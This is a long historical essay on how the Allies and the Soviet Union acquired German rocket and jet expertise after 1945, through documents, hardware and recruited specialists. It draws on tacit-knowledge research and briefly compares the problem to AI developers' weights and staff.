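# How German rocket and jet expertise was transferred after 1945, and what it suggests for AI

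## German rockets and jets in 1945, and knowledge that is hard to write down

After the Second World War, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took rocket and aircraft technology out of Germany. They took drawings, test reports, missiles, machine tools and several thousand specialists. The specialists included scientists, engineers, technicians and skilled workers, and many had no university degree. How much of a captured technology can a state get from the papers and machines, and how much only from the people?

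The historian Christoph Mick (2010), in *Serving Two Dictators*, writes that the Western Allies brought home only a few hundred specialists and preferred to work from German documents, while the Soviet Union relied much more on the people and moved around three thousand of them between 1945 and 1947. This probably overstates the difference, since Michael Neufeld, a curator at the US National Air and Space Museum, counts at least 1,000 people brought to the United States by the 1960s, in an interview published as the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). AI developers now face a similar question about how much of their knowledge is in documents and how much is in people. They guard their written secrets and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), while their staff move between employers and countries.

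### How the V-2 worked

The most prized item was the V-2, which its engineers called the A-4. It was a ballistic missile, meaning that its engine burned only at the start of the flight and the missile then coasted to its target. The V-2 stood 46 feet tall and weighed 12.7 tons at take-off, according to ibiblio's *The A-4 Rocket*, an appendix to a British official history compiled from German sources. About nine of those tons were propellant, made up of a fuel of alcohol mixed with water and the liquid oxygen needed to burn it.

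The engine needed both liquids delivered very fast and under high pressure. Hydrogen peroxide and sodium permanganate reacted to make steam, which spun a 580-horsepower turbine that drove two pumps. This assembly, the turbopump, forced 128 pounds of alcohol and 159 pounds of oxygen into the combustion chamber every second, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 Rocket*. It took seven years to develop, according to *A4 / V2 Rocket in detail*, a page on the specialist site V2 Rocket History.

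The temperature inside the chamber reached about 4,800 degrees Fahrenheit, enough to melt steel, so the engineers used the fuel, alcohol, as a coolant. The pump sent alcohol through the gap between the chamber's double walls, where it absorbed heat on its way to the injectors. A second line fed alcohol through fine holes in the inner wall. According to the Deutsches Museum, this alcohol spread along the wall as a thin film and cooled it further by evaporating.

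Walter Thiel, who designed the engine, also had to keep combustion stable at full size. He took the injector cup from a smaller engine and arranged eighteen copies in circles on the chamber's head, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*. Anyone who captured the engine could count the cups, but could not learn from the finished chamber what earlier trials on smaller engines had shown about why to use many small ones.

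Gyroscopes sensed when the missile strayed from its set attitude. An analog computer turned their signals into commands for motors, which moved four rudders on the fins and four graphite vanes in the exhaust. The vanes mattered most just after lift-off, when the missile was moving too slowly for the rudders to work. After about four seconds of vertical flight, the missile began to tilt towards its target. An accelerometer or a radio signal then shut the engine down at a chosen speed, and that speed set the range. The engine burned for at most 65 seconds and stopped about 20 miles up. The missile coasted to a height of 50 to 60 miles and came down as far as 200 to 220 miles away.

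The V-2's engine produced 56,000 pounds of thrust, or 25 tons. Before 1945 neither Britain, the United States nor the Soviet Union had a long-burning rocket engine of more than about 1.5 tons. Engineers fired the US Army's Private A in the Californian desert in December 1944. Its motor produced 1,000 pounds of thrust for about 30 seconds, according to the hobby site Bricks in Space. Its boosters produced 22,000 pounds, but for only 0.18 seconds. The best of its 24 rounds flew 11.3 miles, about a twentieth of the V-2's range, according to Weebau's *Private A and Private F*. In October 1945 an American research rocket, the WAC Corporal, climbed more than 40 miles, then a national record according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Corporal* (2016). A V-2 fired straight up had passed 100 miles in June 1944.

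### From 1936 to 1944

Wernher von Braun, the program's technical head, had been building rockets for the German Army since 1932. By the end of 1934 his group had flown two small ones to heights of 2.2 and 3.5 kilometres. In the summer of 1936 he and his colleague Walter Riedel began planning a far larger missile, the A-4, around an engine with 25 tons of thrust. Their Army superior, Walter Dornberger, set the requirements: a one-ton payload, a range of 172 miles, and a size that road vehicles could carry. Poor stability in a smaller rocket, the A-3, delayed the project. The engineers flew another test model, the A-5, before settling the A-4's design around 1938 or 1939.

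The first V-2 launches, in 1942, failed. On 3 October 1942 a V-2 from Peenemünde, the German Army's research centre on the Baltic coast, flew 118 miles and reached a height of 60 miles, according to Astronomy's *Oct. 3, 1942* (2025); other accounts put the height at 52.5 miles. That flight came six years after the first plans and almost two years before the Army first fired the V-2 in combat, on 8 September 1944.

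In those last two years, the program's paperwork lagged behind the missile itself, which limited what a captor could hope to find in the files. In September 1943 von Braun told an official commission that development was practically complete, but in the middle of 1944 the program still had no complete list of the missile's parts.

Germany's lead in jet engines was much narrower. It had turbojets in series production and a jet fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262, in combat from the summer of 1944, but Britain's Gloster Meteor entered service at about the same time. German firms also mass-produced the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with a much simpler pulsejet engine. German work on high-speed aerodynamics surprised the Allies more. German researchers had years of wind-tunnel data on swept-back wings, which delay the steep rise in drag near the speed of sound. By August 1940, Rudolf Hermann's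 group at Peenemünde was testing models of the A-4 at nearly twice the speed of sound.

### Mittelwerk

Concentration camp prisoners built the V-2s. By 1943 the war had left German factories short of skilled workers, and the leaders of the rocket program, together with Albert Speer's armaments ministry, decided to use prisoners of the SS, as Neufeld explains in the National WWII Museum interview. After Allied air raids that August, Hitler and the SS chief Heinrich Himmler moved assembly into the Mittelwerk plant, in tunnels near the town of Nordhausen. The prisoners came from the Dora camp and at first lived in the tunnels, in cold, dust and filth. Dora grew into a system of camps in which up to 25,000 people died, roughly 30 percent of its prisoners.

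Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of those deaths to the V-2 program and estimates that the missile killed about 5,000 people. Other estimates of the missile's victims run as high as 9,000, which is still fewer than the number who died producing it.

Mick writes that the leading engineers regularly visited the production tunnels, saw how the prisoners suffered, and were mainly interested in raising output. Dornberger and Arthur Rudolph, a senior member of the rocket team, had explicitly asked for prisoners. After the war the engineers mostly denied knowing about this. Irmgard Gröttrup, whose husband Helmut later led the German rocket team in the Soviet Union, told the Soviet engineer Boris Chertok that most of the experts had known little about it. Von Braun's circle cited his brief arrest by the Gestapo in March 1944, after talk at a party about spaceships and losing the war, as proof that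 they had only been using the regime for peaceful ends. Von Braun had joined the Nazi party in 1937 and become a junior SS officer in 1940, both apparently under outside pressure, in Neufeld's judgement. Neufeld regards von Braun's connection to the crimes as a fact, but the extent of his responsibility as debatable.

### Knowing how, and being able to say how

Officials in the 1940s often said they wanted German "know-how", the practical knowledge needed to make a technology work. Some know-how is on paper, and the rest is tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

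The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the claim that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Someone can ride a bicycle well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi explains that people know things in two ways. They attend to some things directly, and they rely on others in order to do so. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on dozens of small muscular acts. If she turned her whole attention to her muscles, she could no longer ride.

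Polanyi grants that a motion study can identify some of those acts. But the cyclist knew how to perform them before anyone described them, and a learner who has mastered each one separately still has to find the knack of putting them together. A teacher's instructions also leave things out, and they work only when the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gaps. Polanyi gives the example of medical students, who can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but can't use that knowledge until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

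Lasers are a closer comparison to missiles than bicycles are. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new one. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the device in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. It was a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, while earlier gas lasers had worked only up to about half that pressure. Builders had to pass an even electrical discharge through the gas without letting the discharge collapse into an arc. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and a person who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed members of each, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser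 suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and had a considerable literature to draw on. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve links that Collins traced, someone moved for a longer stay. Go-betweens helped only if they had built the laser themselves. Both attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one failed.

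Part of the difficulty was deliberate secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But much of what went missing had not been deliberately hidden. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins gave another example decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance would stop the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a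 metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show how long the wire should be, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

Having a working machine to copy did not guarantee success either. One British group built what its members thought was an exact replica of a laser that worked elsewhere, but the replica did not work. They could not work out why, and they gave up.

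Collins's laser study is good evidence that working from documents alone takes time and money, but much weaker evidence that it cannot be done. Collins looked at about a dozen laboratories and conceded that the case suited his argument unusually well, since the field was too new for its skills to have become part of ordinary training. He also reported that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version, so reinvention was clearly possible. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers in such detail that an American laboratory set out to build from it, though it first telephoned the authors. Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) called the significance of tacit knowledge moot.

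### Unwritten and unwritable

Knowledge can be called "tacit" because nobody has written it down or because nobody can, and the two cases would call for different measures from a captor. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, deliberately includes both. He defines tacit knowledge as things that pass between scientists by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions, and he sorts it into five kinds.

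Much of this knowledge could be written down but has not been. People conceal some of it, or a journal has no room for it. Some goes unsaid because the expert does not realize that the learner needs to be told and the learner does not know what to ask, which is roughly what happened with the banister rail. Some consists of habits whose importance the expert has never noticed. The short capacitor lead seems to have been one of these, and once somebody understood why it mattered, a single sentence was enough to pass it on.

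The remaining two kinds are harder to write down. The first is knowledge that people can learn only by having something pointed out to them or by feeling it, because words and photographs do not convey it. The second is made up of abilities that people pick up by long imitation and use without knowing how, as they do when speaking their native language. Philosophers disagree about whether science could ever spell out this second kind, but Collins notes that the disagreement makes little practical difference, since nobody can spell it out now.

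If a victor needs only knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, it can interrogate the specialists, order them to write reports, and send them home. The V-2's missing parts list was a gap of this kind. If the knowledge can't be written down, the specialists have to work alongside the victor's own engineers, perhaps for years. In both cases the specialists' value should fall with time, as the engineers around them learn the skills or somebody builds equipment that makes those skills unnecessary.

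### What the receiver already knows

Knowledge transfer depends as much on the receiver as on the supplier. The receiver's side is usually called absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Firms that do their own research make better use of other people's, and manufacturing experience helps in the same way. One well-informed go-between is often not enough, because the colleagues who receive the information need some background too. A firm that neglects a field early may be unable to catch up later. Collins saw something similar among the laser builders, where the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already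 had.

For a state that wants to copy a missile, the term has to cover suppliers, factories and money as well as knowledge. It is also harder to say what the Germans contributed, because a country with its own rocket engineers can make better use of a captured specialist but also needs him less. Both main rivals had such engineers before any Germans arrived. The Americans had the group that developed the Private and the WAC Corporal rockets. Soviet engineers had built more than a hundred experimental rocket engines, although Stalin's purges had sent several of their leading designers to prison camps.

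## Collecting documents, machines and people, 1944–1947

The Western Allies began planning their search of Germany while still fighting their way towards it. Britain and the United States jointly formed the Combined Intelligence Objectives Subcommittee (CIOS), which picked scientific and industrial sites and put the most important on a secret Black List. Units called T-Forces travelled with the invading armies to secure those sites. They included combat troops, bomb squads, engineers, translators and interrogators. At first the Allies wanted weapons technology that might help against Japan, but British and American officials soon wanted German methods for civilian industry too.

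The historian Douglas O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, compared the American, British and French efforts using archives from all three countries. He found that in September 1944 the acting chairman of the US War Production Board complained that nobody was yet trying to get German "know how", which only engineers on the ground could obtain. A new committee in Washington then began recruiting investigators from American companies. They usually spent two or three months on the trip, in uniform and with a nominal rank equivalent to colonel. They could question managers and technicians, copy papers but not remove them, and tag machines for seizure as reparations. Each was supposed to write a report afterwards that any firm could buy, but many never did or handed in only a terse summary.

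The joint Allied command broke up in the summer of 1945, and CIOS ended with it. After that, the Field Information Agency, Technical (FIAT) coordinated the American teams in Germany, and the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS) ran the British ones. At the end of 1946, BIOS estimated that about 10,000 British investigators had gone to Germany, compared with about 600 Americans.

### The rocket archive and the missiles

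The US Army pursued the rocket program separately. Werner Osenberg, who ran the planning office of Germany's Reich Research Council, had compiled a list of scientists and engineers for the government to recall from military service to research. In March 1945 a laboratory technician at Bonn University found pieces of the Osenberg List in a lavatory, and they reached British and then American intelligence. Major Robert Staver of US Army Ordnance used them to draw up his own list of rocket specialists to find, with von Braun at the top.

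Von Braun had meanwhile told two of his staff to hide the Peenemünde archive. In early April they stacked about 14 tons of drawings and test reports in a disused mine in the Harz mountains and sealed the gallery with explosives. Staver found the papers and removed them in late May, just before British troops took over the district. Another Ordnance team collected parts for about 100 V-2s from the Mittelwerk plant and sent them by rail to Antwerp, on their way to New Mexico. The team hurried because the plant lay in the zone assigned to the Soviet Union. Soviet searchers arrived in July and had to start from what was left.

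The Army had the archive, the hardware and, within months, many of the specialists. It never had to rely on just one of these, so American rocketry is a poor test of what documents can do alone. Civilian industry is a better test, because most firms received only a report.

### The microfilm program

Microfilm became cheap in the late 1920s, and a movement of librarians and scientists hoped it would put all the world's knowledge within anyone's reach. Some of them later worked on the captured German material, and O'Reagan argues that they brought their optimism with them. In August 1945 President Truman ordered the "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" of enemy scientific and industrial information. Investigators chose what to film at each plant and shipped the film home for processing. One visit to the German firm Degussa yielded about 110,000 pages.

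According to O'Reagan's dissertation, FIAT looked at 67 plants and estimated that its staff would have to screen 3 billion pages to select 33 million, which would take about eleven years. Officials thought this unrealistic and tried to collect less. In late 1946 they believed they had filmed about half of what they wanted, and O'Reagan calculates from their figures that the American target was then about 7.8 million frames. In a later essay, he writes that the American program screened about 3 billion pages, but the dissertation is more detailed, so that number is probably the original forecast rather than the amount screened.

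Counts of the reports differ as well. According to figures quoted by O'Reagan, by the end of June 1946 FIAT's staff had made more than 3,400 trips inside Germany, seized 55 tons of papers and handled over 29,000 reports. Johannes-Geert Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, puts the number of reports Allied intelligence units wrote between 1944 and 1947 at just over 3,000. FIAT's figure is for reports it handled, and probably includes interim reports and other agencies' work.

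Copying the documents was easier than finding and using the information in them. A reel might hold a thousand pages under a label that named only the industry. The pages were in German, and as late as 1958 only 49 percent of American scientists claimed to know any foreign language. Some customers waited more than a year for documents they had ordered. A British processing unit reported in February 1946 that perhaps 5 percent of the documents in a batch had real value for industry, and that only an expert could identify them because the titles didn't help.

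The American staff sometimes could not find documents in their own holdings. They hired a "sleuth" to track down papers from IG Farben, the German chemical combine. Otherwise they depended on the memory of Dorothy Gordon, who had built up the department and knew the history of practically every report. Cassidy (2019), in *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, a review of O'Reagan's later book, notes that many American reels stayed unread because they had no index. When the oil embargo of the 1970s revived interest in making fuel from coal, researchers found that masses of the German files on the subject were still untranslated.

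### British doubts about reports

British officials had at first preferred written reports for fairness, since anyone could read them. The state was paying for the search, so the Foreign Office argued that the results should benefit the public and not a few favoured firms. BIOS put competing companies on the same team so that each would stop the others from leaving out the interesting parts. Its head, Derek Wood, boasted that this made British reports better than American ones, and John Green, who ran the American publishing effort, admitted he was envious.

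But complaints came within months. In July 1946 an official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power said that few reports, if any, contained enough for a firm to introduce a German process in Britain. By October the Board of Trade, which was in charge of BIOS, agreed. It expected firms with little research capacity of their own to have the most trouble, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict.

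O'Reagan gives the example of Courtaulds, a British textile and chemical company that had already sent a team to IG Farben's plant at Dormagen, near Cologne. In May 1946 it asked BIOS for further visits, because the information it needed to build its own plant "can only be obtained from the Dormagen technicians". The historian Ian Turner, otherwise scathing about British policy, counts Courtaulds' acquisition of German rayon technology as a success, so the company seems to have eventually got what it wanted.

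In October 1946 the Association of British Chemical Manufacturers told Wood that a report was very rarely enough to transfer a process, and that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words". It also said that first-hand investigation would eliminate much of the usual trial and error in setting up a plant. This last claim is more modest and easier to believe. It implies that a firm with only a report could still set up the plant, but more slowly and at greater cost. Collins's study of the laser builders supports roughly the same conclusion.

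American toolmakers ran into the problem at an earlier stage, when they tried to write the reports. The general manager of the National Machine Tool Builders' Association said that engineers came out of Germany with a lot to report but had great difficulty putting it into words. He proposed sending an advertising copywriter to London to help, but this does not seem to have worked. Another American manufacturer, Good-All Electric, was not especially impressed by the reports on German machines but still wanted to send mechanics to see the machines. The company explained that a mechanic can often work out how to make a machine more easily by looking it over than by studying photographs.

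Some of these witnesses had a commercial interest in the answer. The chemical manufacturers were lobbying for visits by individual firms, and a company that had paid for an investigation had little reason to want its report to teach rivals as much as it had learned itself. But BIOS had designed its mixed teams to prevent concealment, and officials with no commercial interest reached the same view as the firms.

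A report might also lead to nothing because the process it described was no improvement. O'Reagan documents at length that many investigators found little in Germany worth copying. One American had expected German high-pressure hydraulics to be far ahead but found equipment with a much lower safety factor than American industry used. American technologists who inspected the German synthetic-rubber plants judged their own processes superior in many respects. In the same month that they complained about the reports, the British chemical manufacturers wrote that really novel German processes were comparatively few. The Courtaulds case is stronger evidence than the general complaints because the company wanted the process and still could not build the plant from what its team had brought home.

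From July 1946 BIOS let individual firms send engineers to German plants for longer stays and asked them for fewer reports. Staff were told in one memorandum that a "bite out of the apple" was better than a "smell all round". The change created a diplomatic problem, because Britain could give the Americans a copy of a report but not a British engineer's experience.

A separate British panel, chaired by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, tried to bring Germans into British industry. Darwin thought employing them was the only way to find out what use they were. But the panel placed only eight people in car manufacturing and 93 in the chemical industry, four of them in dyestuffs. Carl Glatt, who wrote the most thorough study of the British program, concluded that trade unions and their political allies had effectively blocked hiring on the shop floor, where the Germans' skills would have been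 most useful.

### American and French assumptions

American officials never agreed on what "know-how" meant. Some meant skill that comes only from practice. Others meant details that an investigator could write down, and one blamed a failed attempt to copy a machine on a lack of the know-how "available both in the report and in Germany". O'Reagan thinks this explains much of what looked to the British like incompetence. Filming everything, for example, makes sense if know-how consists of details that can be recorded.

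French civilian officials started from nearly the opposite belief. In March 1946 the economics ministry's service for German affairs argued that a leading scientist who moves to another country is "practically rendered sterile", because his work depends on the people around him, and that he recovers only after making new contacts. The head of FIAT's French counterpart agreed, saying that researchers work in teams and that it was pointless to hope a few technicians could carry on without theirs. The French planned instead to leave German laboratories where they were and place French trainees in them, who would learn German methods and watch for forbidden research.

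The Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021), introducing an interview with O'Reagan, calls the French efforts fruitful and the British and American reports relatively ineffective. O'Reagan's dissertation is less favorable about the trainees. By March 1947 French officials were hearing that the Germans saw the trainees as agents of the occupation and would not confide in them, and that the trainees were learning little science. Working beside an expert does not help much if the expert does not want to teach. O'Reagan thinks the policy probably did more good later, through lasting ties between French and German laboratories, but he has little direct evidence for this. The French military did not share the civilians' doubts about moving people, and it hired German rocket engineers.

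### Where paper was enough

Written material was most useful to people who already knew the field. Investigators from the Koppers Company, an American engineering firm, judged German oil refining considerably behind American practice, but thought the German test data worth copying because it might save some time. Another American investigator called the design data on swept-back wings "a very important addition" to what his side knew. An engineer who understands what the experimenters measured can use such data without being able to repeat the experiment.

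Some companies benefited simply from learning that something could be done. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product by a process unrelated to the German one, but said the German example had given it the confidence to start. It thought this was the most common benefit of the investigations. Du Pont reported few direct gains but some basic ideas for further development. Both firms were responding to an agency that had asked them how valuable its work was, so they may have overstated the benefits out of politeness.

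FIAT also had German scientists write up their own work. Its *FIAT Reviews of German Science* surveyed wartime research in a series that included 27 volumes on medicine and pharmaceuticals, 24 on chemistry and 16 on physics. Almost every scientist who had taken part in German nuclear research contributed to the survey of nuclear physics. British officials noted that the authors were very willing because they were anxious to see their work in print. These were academic scientists, who were used to writing for colleagues they had never met, while a process engineer at Dormagen was not used to this and had less to gain from it.

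In March 1947 *Pravda* accused the British of publishing reports so inadequate that they were worthless, but the Soviet embassy was buying all of them, along with the American reports. The American side put the cost of these purchases at $400,000 a year.

### From Overcast to Paperclip

The United States started recruiting specialists in July 1945 under a secret program called Overcast, with the stated aim of shortening the war against Japan. According to O'Reagan, officials renamed it Paperclip after the first name leaked, and widened its purpose. The new name referred to the clips on the candidates' files. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), which answered to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran the program. Overcast had offered short contracts to men who left their families in Germany. Under Paperclip, the specialists could bring their families, stay long term and eventually become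 citizens.

FIAT opposed the program in September 1945. It feared that the Germans would learn American technology at work and take it home, which would help rebuild Germany's arms industry.

Hagmann follows one recruit, Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer whose department had supplied the German forces with fuses for bombs and shells. Most recruits waited for the Americans to approach them, but Ziegler looked for a job in the United States himself, and in March 1947 he received a contract from the Army's Signal Corps. He arrived without a valid visa and lived under military custody. An officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949 the Signal Corps sent him to Niagara Falls with an escort so that he could cross into Canada and come back as a legal immigrant. He obtained permanent residence in 1952 and citizenship in 1954.

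Ziegler had left Germany before a denazification court reached a verdict, and the court dropped the case because he was absent. American investigators looked into each candidate's politics and criminal record, but membership of the Nazi party did not rule anyone out. The policy that Truman approved in September 1946 excluded only those who had been more than nominal members or had actively supported Nazism or militarism, which left a good deal of room for judgement. When the American military government in Germany sent security reports that would have kept out people the services wanted, the JIOA asked for new ones. The journalist Linda Hunt exposed this in the 1980s using declassified files. In von Braun's case, officials first described him as a potential security threat and, some months later, wrote that he might not be one.

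During the 1950s the screeners' attention moved from Nazi pasts to communist sympathies, and from 1955 they gave candidates polygraph tests.

### How many people came

Published headcounts for Paperclip range from about 600 to about 1,700, mostly because they count different things. The lowest, 642, is the number of foreign specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programs between May 1945 and December 1952. A few were neither German nor Austrian. Recruitment continued under other names until at least the early 1960s, so totals that run to later years should be higher. Hagmann cites Neufeld's estimate of about 900 Germans and Austrians, which Neufeld later raised to at least 1,000.

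The highest figure, 1,704, is the number of names in the Foreign Scientist Case Files at the US National Archives. The JIOA opened files on people it was only considering, and some of them never left Europe. Others reached the United States by a different route. Popular histories often say that Paperclip brought over about 1,600 people. That figure is much closer to the number of files than to any count of arrivals, and it may include people who never came. Safer figures for specialists who moved to the United States are 642 by the end of 1952 and roughly 1,000 by the 1960s.

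### Exploitation and denial

American officials took specialists for two reasons, which they called exploitation and denial. Exploitation meant using what a specialist knew, and denial meant keeping him away from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Denial became the stronger motive as relations with Moscow worsened. It could also apply to allies, as when American officials jailed Herman Ehrenspeck, a V-weapons researcher, after he threatened to leave for the French zone rather than give FIAT his papers.

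The Americans took some people to keep them from working for other powers, whether or not the United States had a use for them. The US Army moved about 400 scientists and their families from Jena, which became part of the Soviet zone, to Heidenheim in the American zone. The United States offered jobs to only a few of them. In March 1946 a group in Heidenheim complained that the Americans had "completely wasted" their talents since the previous July. FIAT commissioned its reviews of German science partly to give such people something to do. Three years later a secret American list named Austrian scientists whom the United States wanted to keep from returning to Austria "at all costs", because Vienna lay inside the Soviet zone. The list included the physicists Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, who were all already living in other countries.

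The number of recruits is a poor measure of how much know-how the United States absorbed. Cassidy writes that many of the scientists the Allies moved had too little to do because nobody needed their skills. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialized in radioactive elements, arrived in New York with her husband in June 1953. Most government laboratories were not interested in her or expected delays over her security clearance. The JIOA put the couple up in a hotel and wrote to more than 20 large companies, including Shell, General Motors and Ford. After more than six months of waiting and interviews, she went to work for Monsanto as an analytical chemist.

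## Rebuilding the V-2 in Soviet-occupied Germany, 1945–1946

Soviet troops reached Peenemünde on 5 May 1945 and found it almost deserted. The historian Asif Siddiqi writes in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000) that a team of artillery officers and engineers spent several days at the end of the month searching heaps of rubbish there. They also questioned the Germans who had stayed behind, many of whom had long experience in the workshops, but none of whom was an expert on the missile's design.

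The Mittelwerk plant was more useful. V-2s stood there in various stages of assembly. *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (Harrison, 2000) counts ten complete missiles among the Soviet finds. At Lehesten, further south, the Americans had left the engine test stand almost untouched. An underground store nearby held more than fifty new combustion chambers that the Germans had already tested. Joachim Umpfenbach, a German propulsion expert, directed the first new firings in September 1945, and a Soviet engineer took charge of the site the same month.

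The Soviet teams had much less success finding documents, especially on guidance. In the autumn Vasily Mishin, a young aircraft engineer, traced an archive to Prague, where a German office had coordinated the V-2's suppliers. Boris Chertok, who led much of the Soviet work on guidance, remembered the archive as a large find that made it easier to start restoring the drawings. But according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II*, it contained only an incomplete technical description and lacked the general drawings.

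### What Soviet engineers already knew

The first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket flew near Moscow in August 1933 and climbed about 400 metres. Its builders were enthusiasts working largely in their spare time under an aircraft engineer named Sergei Korolev. That autumn the government merged the group with a Leningrad laboratory where Valentin Glushko designed rocket engines. Glushko later developed at least fifty small engines, the strongest with 600 kilograms of thrust, while Korolev worked on winged missiles and a rocket-powered glider. The new institute's great success was the solid-fuel rockets it developed for the Katyusha, a truck-mounted launcher that fired them in salvoes.

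During Stalin's purges, the secret police shot Marshal Tukhachevsky, the institute's patron in the army, in June 1937. The following January they shot the institute's former director and his deputy, who had designed the Katyusha's rockets. They arrested Glushko and Korolev in 1938. Korolev dug earth at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where he lost half his teeth to scurvy. He then worked in prison design bureaus, where from late 1942 he worked under Glushko on rocket boosters for aircraft. Both men went free in the summer of 1944.

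Georgy Tyulin, an artillery officer on the first team at Peenemünde, later said that without the arrests Soviet rocketry would have reached a very high level by the late 1930s. Harrison agrees that the arrests set back work on rocket aircraft, but thinks Soviet designers probably would not have built a long-range missile even without them. Such a missile was very expensive and had no obvious military use at the time. Tyulin's claim is hard to accept in full, because Britain and the United States had no purges and did not build a long-range missile either.

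By 1945 a few Soviet engineers had also studied the V-2. In August 1944 they collected wreckage from a German test range in Poland and took it to Moscow. Mishin and his colleagues worked out the missile's layout and pneumatic systems from the pieces and calculated its trajectories. Within about two months their chief recommended recreating it. But the head of the aviation industry, Aleksey Shakhurin, preferred aircraft and broke up the group that November. Trained people could evidently learn a good deal about the missile's design from wreckage, though they were still a long way from being able to build it.

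### Institute RABE and the hiring of Gröttrup

Chertok had belonged to the group that studied the wreckage. In July 1945 he moved into a villa in Bleicherode, near Nordhausen, that von Braun had occupied a few months earlier. With about a dozen Germans he founded Institute RABE (from the German for "rocket building and development"). He ran it jointly with a German engineer, and it soon hired dozens more people from the surrounding district. Few of them had worked on rockets, but some, such as the gyroscope specialist Kurt Magnus, had closely related skills.

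The institute concentrated on guidance and control. Korolev, who had arrived in September, complained that it was neglecting the rest of the missile. Its co-director, Nikolai Pilyugin, replied sharply that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the body as well as the Germans, but "we still don't know how to make the instruments". Chertok recalls the quarrel in *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoirs. Soviet industry could absorb the technology for some parts of the missile more easily than for others, because it had years of practice with sheet metal and very little with this kind of instrument.

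Chertok sent messengers into the American zone to find people who had worked at Peenemünde. One went to recruit von Braun, but American soldiers intercepted the messenger and escorted him back. The mayor of Bleicherode had more success when he crossed the river Werra with offers for the Germans at Witzenhausen. Helmut Gröttrup, who had been assistant to the head of Peenemünde's guidance laboratory, made at least two secret visits to discuss terms and moved to the Soviet zone with his family in mid-September. Siddiqi and Harrison both explain his choice mainly by his wish to stay in Germany. The Americans would not offer him that, but the Soviets let him stay for thirteen months.

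Gröttrup received a high salary and his own bureau. His first task was to write an engineering history of Peenemünde, including the technical problems the Germans had met in developing a working missile. He finished it in mid-1946, and Chertok considered it the most complete and objective account of the subject. Much of what Gröttrup knew was therefore tacit only in the sense that nobody had yet asked him to write it down. He also knew which firms had supplied which parts, and he suggested former colleagues to recruit, some of whom then joined the Soviet side too.

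### Institute Nordhausen

For months no ministry in Moscow wanted responsibility for the missile. Shakhurin tried to recall his aviation engineers from Germany, but General Lev Gaydukov, who supervised the rocket work there, ignored the order. Gaydukov had also given Stalin a list of former prisoners he wanted to employ, including Korolev and Glushko. In March 1946 he combined RABE and the other scattered groups into Institute Nordhausen, with himself as director and Korolev as chief engineer.

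Mishin's bureau at Sömmerda restored the drawings, first in German and then in Russian translation. Glushko ran the engine work at Lehesten and at a factory near Nordhausen. Tyulin's theorists calculated trajectories in a former savings bank. Workers assembled the missiles at Kleinbodungen, in a former repair depot known as Plant No. 3 or the Zentralwerke.

By October 1946 the whole institute employed 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Some accounts give these figures for the Zentralwerke alone, which was far smaller. In May the Zentralwerke had two Soviet staff and 330 Germans, 277 of them mechanics and other workers. Harrison puts the number of German rocket specialists at 1,200 in the spring of 1946, which suggests that most of the institute's Germans did manual or clerical work.

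The institute obtained each part of the missile in a different way:

- **Engines:** Glushko's group test-fired captured combustion chambers at Lehesten, and the factory near Nordhausen completed the turbopumps.
- **Gyroscopes:** Siemens had made the originals, but the Soviet engineers ordered twenty sets from the optical firm Zeiss in Jena, which delivered the last of them in September.
- **Control electronics:** Searchers collected parts from the ruins of Mittelwerk. Germans fetched others from the western zones, where they traded food, tobacco and alcohol for components. This was still not enough, so the institute opened a new instrument factory.

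Magnus and a colleague had warned that the Zeiss gyroscopes would be less precise than the Siemens ones. Chertok admits that this did not much bother the Soviet engineers, who realized only when they flew the missiles in the Soviet Union that the Germans had been right. The instruments and the instructions for making them existed, but judging how good the copies would be took experience.

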